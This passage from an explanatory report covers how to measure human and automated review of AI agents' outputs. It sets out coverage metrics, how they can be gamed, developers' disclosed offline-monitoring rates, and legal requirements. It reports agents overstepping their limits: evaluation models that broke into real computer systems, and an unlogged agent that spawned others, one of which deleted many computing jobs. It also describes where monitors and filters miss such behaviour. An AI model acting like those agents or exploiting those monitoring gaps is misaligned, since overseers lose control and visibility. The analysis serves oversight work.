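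Park and colleagues do not test whether a model's stated confidence is lower for serious errors specifically. A team can find out by comparing the scores of right and wrong items separately in each class. If confidence is lower for faulty messages than for correct ones, but the same for faulty and correct contract changes, it predicts only the frequent errors. An overall average would hide this, because nearly all the errors are in messages.

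A second model's verdict can also look more reliable than it is if the model is tested only on clear cases. Pan and colleagues gave six models exact scores for two responses on five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. All six models got every clear case right. But when each response was better on something, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases.

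Asking twice would not have solved the problem, because a model can give the same wrong verdict both times. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, they found 577 cases where a model picked the same unsupported winner in both orders. In every case, the model had followed a majority of the criteria, which the instructions prohibited. Models that could reason at length before answering broke this rule only twice in 9,720 judgments based on exact scores. Four reasoning models did much worse when they judged real responses, and even the best named a winner in 16 of 45 cases where it should have declined. These were judgments about which response was better, so they don't show how often a second model would miss a dangerous action.

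### When the model changes

A test of a risk score applies to the specific combination of agent, instructions and scoring model tested. If only the scoring model changes, the team can test the new one on the randomly selected items it has already reviewed, without extra reviews. If the agent's model or instructions change substantially, its outputs and errors may change too, so the team should review new outputs and repeat the test, ideally before the new version handles real work.

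At 100 reviews a week, reviewing about 140 items in each group takes just under three weeks. Until the results are in, the team can select items by stakes alone, which doesn't depend on the old score.

Between changes, the random reserve provides a slower check of the score. At 55 messages a week, it yields about 36 errors every three months. About 11 of them will be in the top-scored tenth if the score still works as it did in the first test, compared with about four if it has stopped working. A monthly test would rest on only about a dozen errors, so testing every three months is reasonable for an agent that stays the same.

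The test needs more reviews when the agent makes fewer errors. If a new version gets 1% of messages wrong instead of 5%, and the error rate in the top tenth by score is still three times that, the comparison needs about 760 reviews in each group instead of 140. At 100 reviews a week in total, that takes 15 weeks, by which time the company may have replaced the agent again. The team would then have to rely more on planted errors and past incidents, or pay for a larger sample when the new version arrives.

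## Counting coverage by item or by consequence

In the constructed example, a team that reads all 100 class C changes and 100 refunds reviews 2% of the agent's actions and 75% of the money at stake in them. The team could correctly give its managers either figure as the share of the agent's work it reviews.

### Three measures of coverage

Item coverage is the share of items that people reviewed. Stakes coverage and expected-loss coverage are the shares of total stakes and total expected loss that fall on those items. If sᵢ is the stakes of item i and pᵢ is its probability of being wrong:

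Item coverage = number of reviewed items / number of all items

Stakes coverage = Σ sᵢ over reviewed items / Σ sᵢ over all items

Expected-loss coverage = Σ pᵢsᵢ over reviewed items / Σ pᵢsᵢ over all items

For this team, stakes coverage is ($1,460,000 + $40,000) / $2,000,000, or 75%. Expected-loss coverage is ($7,300 + $800) / $23,500, or about 34%. It is much lower because the agent makes errors in messages ten times as often as in class C changes, and nobody reads the messages. The table shows average coverage under several ways of using the 200 reviews.

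| Items reviewed | Items | Stakes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 messages | 2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| A flat 2% of everything | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| All changes and 100 refunds | 2% | 75.0% | 34% |
| All changes, the rest in proportion to stakes | 2% | 74.4% | 33% |

Stakes-proportional sampling gives every item a chance of review and lowers stakes coverage by only 0.6 percentage points. The expected loss that reviewers avert falls by about $230 a week, but the team can then estimate how much the agent loses through messages.

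Expected-loss coverage comes closest to measuring how much harm reviewers can prevent, but it depends on estimated error rates. If the team had never read a message, it could easily estimate that 1% of messages were wrong instead of 5%, and it would then report expected-loss coverage of 50% instead of 34% for the same reviews.

### Why count items

Two people with the same log will calculate the same item coverage even if they disagree about how much harm a bad refund does, but they have to settle that disagreement before they can agree on stakes coverage.

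Item coverage is also easier to compare over time. Suppose the team installs an alarm that cuts the stakes of a class C change from $14,600 to $1,400. If reviewers read the same items as before, item coverage stays at 2%, but stakes coverage drops from 75% to 26%. The team appears to be doing worse even though the company is safer.

Counting items can also seem fairer to the people affected, because each refund counts equally. If coverage is measured in dollars, a $400 refund counts ten times as much as a $40 refund, even though the customer waiting for $40 may need the money more.

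This fairness has limits, because a template that goes to 40,000 customers may count as one item, the same as a message to one customer. Pinterest's view-weighted measure comes closer to treating people alike, because it counts each time someone sees the content. A team can also keep its item coverage at 2% without reading any messages in Portuguese. To show whether reviewers neglect a group of customers, the team has to report that group's coverage separately.

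Item coverage is hard to manipulate only if everyone agrees on what an item is. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that one of its automated monitors reads 25% of the exchanges in which the company's most common internal agent software takes an action. If a task has ten such exchanges, sampled independently, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). A company could therefore describe the same monitoring as covering 25% of exchanges or 94% of such tasks.

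### Why count consequences

Item coverage does not measure how much harm each review can prevent. The team's 200 reviews give 2% coverage whether they avert $200 of expected loss a week, as they do for messages, or $8,100.

A target for item coverage also gives reviewers a reason to choose easy work. Suppose reading a class C change takes 30 minutes and reading a message takes two. A team that stopped reading changes could read 1,500 messages in the same time. Its item coverage would rise from 2% to 16%, so a manager who saw only that figure would conclude that review had improved, but its stakes coverage would fall from 75% to 3.5%.

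### Objections to counting consequences

A team that sets the stakes can raise its own score without reviewing anything more. If it increased the stakes of a class C change from $14,600 to $50,000, its stakes coverage would rise from 75% to 91%. Critics would find it hard to show that the $50,000 figure was dishonest, because nobody knows exactly what a bad payment change would cost. A vague category makes the same kind of inflation possible, as GAO found with CBP's undefined "high-risk" vehicles.

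The team can reduce this problem by fixing the stakes before the reporting period and having someone outside the team approve any change. When the stakes change, it can report that week's coverage under both the old and new figures, much as Pinterest compares estimates when it updates its risk score. It should also publish the number of items and reviews in each class. A reader who thinks a bad class C change would cost only $3,000 can then calculate that stakes coverage is about 40%.

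A high figure for stakes coverage can also hide neglect of small items. Class C contains 1% of the actions and 73% of the stakes, so a team that read every Class C change and nothing else would report 73% stakes coverage. Messages and refunds, which make up 69% of the expected loss, would go unread. Reporting coverage for each class would reveal this by showing zero for messages. Expected-loss coverage, at 31%, would also help, but only if reviewers had read enough random messages to know how often messages are wrong. This is a good reason not to publish stakes coverage as a single figure.

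Coverage is hardest to count by consequence when the harms have no common unit. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines the risk from misaligned AI as the total catastrophic harm expected after safeguards are applied. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as an accounting identity but doesn't know how to add up the harm or how to use the total. A company has a similar problem if its agent both issues refunds and screens job applicants, since people will not agree on how many dollars of bad refunds equal one applicant rejected because of her race.

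The company can report rejections of applicants on a separate line instead of combining them with refunds, and state that reviewers read, for example, 50 out of 50. Item coverage works well here because each rejection matters to the applicant, whatever the company stands to lose. Dividing the review budget still puts an implicit price on reading rejections. If reading 50 rejections means reading 50 fewer refunds, the team fails to prevent $400 of losses a week, so it must think each rejection review is worth at least $8. That judgment is much easier to defend than a dollar value for discrimination.

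Stakes are a better guide than item counts to where reviewers should spend their time. Outsiders also need the item counts to tell how much of a high coverage score comes from the weights.

### Coverage and the loss that remains

Coverage shows where reviewers looked, but the remaining loss depends on the errors in items they didn't read and the errors they missed in items they did.

Suppose the team draws a stakes-proportional sample in each of two weeks, and stakes coverage is about 74% both times. Among the sampled messages and refunds, reviewers find no errors in the first week and three total losses in the second. By the earlier calculation, the upper bounds are $16,200 and $41,900. Only the first is within the tolerable loss of $20,000, but a manager who saw only the coverage figures would think the weeks were alike.

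Low coverage can also provide strong evidence. The earlier test of a $100,000 limit needed 60 reviews, or 0.6% of the week's actions. If the number of actions, the total stakes and the limit all grew tenfold, 60 reviews would still be enough, although item coverage would fall to 0.06%.

Auditors judge a sample by comparing its projected misstatement with the tolerable misstatement. In an example from the PCAOB standard, an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. A projection of $10,000 can give reasonable assurance that the actual misstatement is within that limit, but a projection close to $50,000 may leave too much risk that the actual misstatement exceeds it.

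High coverage can also leave reviewers without a useful bound on losses. If they read all the changes and 100 refunds, they get the highest coverage by stakes in the table, but they have no sample of messages from which to calculate a bound for messages. They know only that losses from messages cannot exceed the messages' total stakes of $180,000.

If reviewers read the outputs that carry 75% of the stakes but catch only 80% of the errors in them, review protects only about 60% of the stakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work.

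Reviewers can also be wrong about an item that software has already flagged. Anthropic trains its models on simulated tasks called training environments. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some warnings about these environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A coverage report would still count those environments as reviewed.

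A large number of reviewed runs means little unless the total number of runs is known. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asks what period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company can confirm that there were no other incidents. If these were all the runs and the review missed nothing, there were no others. If they were a random sample of a million runs, the full million could include as many as 55 incidents, at 95% confidence.

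### What AI developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI models to check records of what their internal agents have done, a practice called offline monitoring. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from an AI policy research organization, found no other developer that had published information about it. Anthropic gave these rates in April 2026 for traffic from most of its internal users:

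| What the software reads | Type of internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses only | Extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% |
| Responses only | Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Requests and responses | Actions taken through the most common agent software | 25% |
| Requests and responses | Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
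| Requests and responses | An additional sample of all traffic | 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. Its rates follow stakes to some extent, since it reads a much larger share of actions than of most other traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's later report, lists the same rates and adds that roughly half of the text from agent software passes through the second monitor at some point.

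People review far fewer transcripts than the software does. Further automated filtering discards 95% of the second monitor's flags, and researchers read about 50 agent transcripts a week. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts, of which researchers read at most about one in a million (0.0001%). The corresponding estimate for OpenAI is that staff or software escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions for review.

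These percentages are inferences from the companies' reports, and the two are not directly comparable. They also leave out ordinary checking by employees who ask an agent to do something and then read the result. Anthropic says its staff usually review the work of its models but gives no percentage.

Item coverage of 0.0001% could still include a large share of the dangerous behavior if the filters choose well. There is little public evidence on this. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from a staged attack into a day's traffic, and the later filtering forwarded four. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. In real use, the filtering failed to forward two incidents in which a model accidentally deleted many computing jobs, although the monitor had flagged both.

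GovAI recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment and the share of simulated attacks that reach a human reviewer. The second figure would be more informative about human review than the number of transcripts people read. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but GovAI points out that employees may notice only the obvious cases.

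Coverage figures leave out any activity that isn't logged. The blog post on Anthropic's August report describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started others, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the deletion. Without a record, Anthropic can't confirm its belief that the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own.

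In another case, a setting turned off safeguards against biological misuse for the contractors who rate Anthropic's models. It affected about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026 and also stopped the software from recording what those safeguards would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. During those eleven months, though, a count of recorded flags would have included none from this traffic, however much misuse it contained.

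On August 31, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use involving its frontier models. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and the company did not specify whether it was counting agents, sessions or actions. It also acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews afterward on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Google DeepMind has published a roadmap for monitoring its own coding agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, but a roadmap only sets out plans, so outsiders still cannot compare its coverage with that of the other two companies.

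### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but sets no general percentage of outputs that people must review. *Flow-by-Flow* summarizes Article 14 as requiring oversight by people who can monitor a system's operation and detect and address anomalies. The Act's phrase, quoted by Tech Policy Press, is "effectively overseen", and a company could try to defend a review rate of 0.2% or 20% under it.

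The Act's closest equivalent to a coverage rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Article 14(5) requires two qualified people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This amounts to 100% item coverage for one narrow class of decisions, much like a certainty tier.

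Leaving out a general percentage is reasonable, because a fixed share would reward companies for reviewing whatever is quickest to read. A rule based on stakes would let companies choose the weights. But a regulator can't easily judge whether oversight is effective unless the company publishes what it reviewed and what it found.

US guidance doesn't give a number either. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organizations define and document how people oversee their systems. According to NIST (2026), best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring AI after deployment are still at an early stage. Two companies that both report 25% coverage may therefore be counting different things.

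### A reporting table

Coverage is more useful when a team also reports what reviewers found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record whether a person reviewed each AI-generated research output, what kind of review it was, and how much AI helped. They would also record when each defect was discovered, then report defect rates and time to discovery by severity.

The table below applies a similar approach to one week of the constructed example. The team reads all 100 changes, 40 refunds and a random reserve of 60 actions (55 messages and 5 refunds). Reviewers find three faulty messages in the reserve and one faulty refund among the 40 refunds outside it.

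| Measure | Week of September 28, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Item coverage | 2% (200 of 10,000) |
| Item coverage by class | Changes 100%, refunds 5%, messages 0.6% |
| Stakes coverage | 74.0% ($1,479,100 of $2,000,000) |
| Expected-loss coverage | 33%, using last quarter's error rates |
| Random reserve | 3 of 55 messages wrong, 0 of 5 refunds wrong |
| Losses found and stopped | $460 |
| Projected undetected loss | $17,400 |
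| 95% upper bounds on undetected loss | Messages $25,300, refunds $37,600 |
| Weights last tested | July 6, 2026, on the agent's previous version |
| Known gaps | Customer requests that the agent never answered |

The projected loss is below the $20,000 limit but too close to be reassuring, and each upper bound alone exceeds the limit. The bounds add up to $62,900, but confidence in that total is at least 90% instead of 95%, because either bound could be wrong. These figures assume that reviewers missed no errors in what they read.

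The date of the last test should appear with the agent's version, because even a recent test may have been run on a system that the company has since replaced. According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest stores the versions of its policy, instructions and labeling model with each day's results, which makes it easier to trace a sudden change to its cause. In this example, nobody has tested the weights on the current agent. If a new test showed that the agent gets 10% of messages wrong instead of 5%, expected-loss coverage for the same 200 reviews would fall from 33% to 24%.
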